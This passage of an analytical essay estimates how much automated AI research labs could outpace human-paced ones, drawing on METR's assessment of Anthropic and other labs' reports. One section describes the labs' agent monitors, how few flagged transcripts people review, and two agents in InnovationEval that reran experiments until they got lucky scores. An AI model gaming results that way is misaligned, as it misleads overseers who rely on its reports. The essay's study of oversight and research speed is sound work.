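In a laboratory with no human researchers, improving selection lowers the required value from above the estimated range to near its bottom. If selection does not improve, spending on experiments adds nothing to the loop, because an experiment is worth the same no matter how capable the AI system that chose it is. But the result is sensitive to TasteVal's trend. At the slow end of its interval, with a doubling every 8.8 points, the value needed in the first row rises from 0.16 to 0.23.

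Part of the benefit may also be counted twice. A more capable AI researcher is worth more copies partly because it wastes fewer experiments, and γ may already include that effect, though Jaffe and Sherburn assume it doesn't. The overlap is probably modest, because the estimates of γ come from studies of how well extra thinking makes up for a smaller model on benchmark tasks, most of which involve no choice of experiments.

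Spending on human researchers has a larger effect. In this calculation, their contribution does not grow as AI improves, so every dollar spent on them weakens the loop. When they take a third of the budget, progress sustains itself only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30%.

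## What advantage does an automated research organization have over one paced by people?

In an automated research organization, AI systems choose, run and interpret most experiments. Such an organization could learn faster than one paced by people by fitting more rounds of learning into a month, thinking longer about each experiment, remembering every past result, or running more experiments at once. If both organizations have the same chips, the automated one can't run many more experiments at once, because the chips limit the number. The size of the other advantages depends on how long the experiments take and how often a person has to approve the next one.

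### Ten experiments in sequence

Suppose a project needs ten four-hour experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before. If a person reads the latest result every morning and chooses the next experiment, the project takes ten days. If an AI system takes 20 minutes to read each result and choose the next experiment, the project takes about 43 hours, three of them spent on decisions. The AI system finishes more than five times faster with the same 40 hours of machine time.

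A large lab would run other projects on the machine between those morning decisions. Suppose it has six such projects and one machine. If people pace the work, each project gets one run a day, the machine is always busy, and all six projects finish on the tenth day. An automated lab could take the projects one at a time. It would finish the first in 43 hours and the last on the eleventh day, slightly later than the human-paced lab, because the machine sits idle during each decision. The automated lab completes no more experiments, but its second project can build on the results of the first, and its sixth on the results of the other five.

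Extra rounds also save compute when there is a deadline. Suppose a lab is searching for one bad change among 1,000, and someone has to study each training run to judge whether it failed. With two days to find the change, people have time for two rounds and need 62 runs. The automated lab has time for ten rounds and needs only ten runs, a compute multiplier of about six. With five days, people have time for five rounds and need 15 runs, so the multiplier falls to 1.5.

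The advantage shrinks quickly as runs get longer. The table compares a person who decides every morning, weekends included, with an AI system that decides in 20 minutes.

| Length of each run | Rounds in 30 days, person | Rounds in 30 days, AI system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 540 | 18 |
| 4 hours | 30 | 166 | 5.5 |
| 20 hours | 30 | 35 | 1.2 |
| 1 week | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

A more attentive person would close much of the gap. Someone who starts four-hour runs at nine, one and five o'clock finishes ten of them in 76 hours, so the AI system is only 1.8 times as fast. Some fast decisions don't need an AI researcher, since Bayesian optimization software can pick the next trial within seconds or minutes at any hour. A person's delay in starting the next run matters most when the runs are short and the next choice takes judgment, such as deciding whether a bad result came from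 a bad idea or a bug.

### Thought and memory on the same chips

TasteVal's compute multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't include this gain, because Jaffe and Sherburn counted only GPU time. If an AI system needs 2.3 times fewer runs and takes 20 minutes to choose each one, it finishes a series of four-hour experiments about 13 times as fast as a person who decides once a day. For week-long runs, the speedup is only about 2.3 times, if the multiplier holds for runs that long.

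An organization paced by people can also get most of the benefit of choosing experiments better. A researcher can ask a model each evening which experiment to run next and approve its answer in the morning. Records of past experiments made Claude Opus 5's predictions much more accurate in tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, and a human team can give a model its records just as easily as an automated lab can. An automated lab may still keep better records, because its agents can write down every run, including the failures that people rarely document. It then has to find the few relevant records, since irrelevant ones made predictions worse in Ji and Ding's tests.

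When both organizations have the same chips, the automated one has fewer left for experiments because its AI researchers run on some of them. A lab that gives half its chips to AI researchers needs a compute multiplier of 2 just to learn as much as it would from running experiments on all of them.

Automation might also allow more runs on the same chips. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies said that coding time usually limits small experiments more than computing power does. If AI systems wrote the code, a lab could run many small tests with the compute used for one large run. That only helps if the small tests predict what works at full size, and the researchers gave examples of methods that fail in small models but succeed in large ones.

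The interviewers asked the researchers to imagine a company with 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times as much cognitive labor. Compute would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most saw the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One thought that people are already good at selecting experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. But another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the AI company might run more of those.

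The interviews took place in March 2024, long before AI systems could do much of this work. The sample was also small, with only five people from the interviewers' own network, and their answers vary too widely to settle much. With equal weights, the production function gives a factor of 2 if ρ is −1 and about 17 if ρ is −0.1.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

A thousand copies of one model are less useful than a thousand independent researchers, because the copies tend to misjudge the same ideas. Suppose one copy's scores for proposed experiments have a correlation of 0.5 with the experiments' true quality. If nine copies made independent errors, averaging their scores would raise the correlation to 0.87. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging raises it only to 0.54, and adding more copies barely helps. Averaging the scores of two different models, each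 as accurate as one copy but with errors correlated at only 0.4, would raise it to 0.57.

One of Forethought's interviewees expected copies of a model with the same weights to coordinate better than people do, since companies waste effort on projects of doubtful value and executives can't keep track of everything. But the researcher also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway, in which case better coordination would add little.

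### Waiting for people

Human review can cancel the gain from fast decisions. In the ten-run example, if three of the nine decisions between runs need a person's approval and each approval adds 12 hours, the project takes 79 hours instead of 43.

Anthropic evidently doesn't review its agents' work at anything like that rate. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An automatic monitor checks actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These monitors look for dangerous behavior. They wouldn't catch an agent that reran an experiment until it got a lucky score, as two agents did in InnovationEval, so somebody still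 has to check the research itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No lab has published a comparison of the two kinds of organization on the same chips. The closest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a company where people still work with the AI systems. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to use the models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free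 tokens (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
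| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure is lower when all developers' models are included, and METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. From public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

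METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers speed up. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also include its reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent speedup, as Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

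Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%. To the extent that Tadepalli is right, the doubling overstates what automation would gain on a fixed set of chips.

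### Better experiments or faster engineering?

METR's public findings don't distinguish better experiment selection from faster engineering. AECI scores finished models, which improve whether their developers run better experiments or write the code for ordinary ones faster. Evidence that might distinguish the two, such as how often experiments succeed, is either redacted or missing.

Anthropic's one direct statement on this came in April, when it described Claude Mythos Preview and wrote that the speedup was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, quotes this statement and estimates how much a speedup in coding alone could achieve. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, though it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

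Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that coding and other work combine like this:

researcher output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.83, times as productive. The estimate barely depends on how easily code and other work can replace each other, because researchers would shift their time between them and Kwa's figure of eight already reflects that shift. It does depend on how useful the new code is. In an earlier METR trial, programmers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task, and correcting for that lowers the gain to about 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with Kwa, thought the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times, which would lower the gain to about 1.6.

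With labor's exponent at 0.55 and research compute unchanged, a researcher gain of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less, because part of each new model's improvement comes from more training compute. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, so research at 1.77 times its old speed would make overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Better selection could explain the gap between this and METR's 1.9, but so could more compute for experiments, coding gains after June, or errors in either estimate. METR's other analyses go as low as 1.1, which would leave no gap.

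Cotra instead works backward from the doubling to the labor it requires. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast for software to improve two to three times as fast. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about a 12-fold gain.

These figures assume that AI helps only by speeding up labor. If AI also chose experiments well enough to have the same effect as 2.3 times the compute, researchers would need to work only 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast, rather than four to nine times. A modest speedup in coding combined with much better experiment selection therefore fits METR's result about as well as a huge speedup in labor.

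Staff surveys can't settle this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's employee survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In METR's trial of AI coding tools, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of a similar survey and how long people spent answering it.

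### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reports how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. To measure Claude's share of the research, the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

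IT之家 reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least an equal collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and humans were involved in all of it. Claude rated its own contribution, and the ratings describe who does the work, not how well or how fast. The 26% average also can't show whether Claude leads the choice of experiments or mainly the coding.

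Anthropic's estimates of its own speedup have been more cautious in public than in private. In its August risk report, the company put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a value above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

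OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to AI coding. That share is an input, so the rise does not show how much more the company learned from its experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's own index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. So a lab can hand over most of its coding to AI without visibly changing its pace of progress. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster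 Gemini releases*. These statements could both be true if AI contributes a lot to each improvement but improvements are getting harder to find, which would leave the overall pace the same, or if the lab has sped up since the period its report covered.

### Measurements, inferences and guesses

The best-supported advantages of an automated research organization are ones that an organization paced by people could largely have too, and the evidence is weakest for those that only an automated one would have.

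| Advantage | With the same chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice of experiments | Remains, but people can use the same models | Measured on small tasks with clear scores |
| Memory of past results | Remains, but people can use the same records | Measured in simulated choices about a small model |
| More rounds of learning | Remains if runs are short | Inferred from how long decisions take |
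| More small runs | Remains if coding time was the limit | Inferred from interviews |
| Better coordination among copies | Might remain | Guess |
| Progress 2 to 20 times as fast with full automation | Partly depends on growing compute | Guess |

METR's doubling measures Anthropic's progress, but the share due to AI is a matter of judgment, and the share due to better selection is unknown. A lab could learn more by giving two groups of identical agents the same project and chips, and making one group wait until the next morning for every decision. The difference between their results would show how much the extra rounds help. A third group, with fast decisions but experiments chosen at random from the agents' own proposals, would show how much of the gain depends on choosing well.
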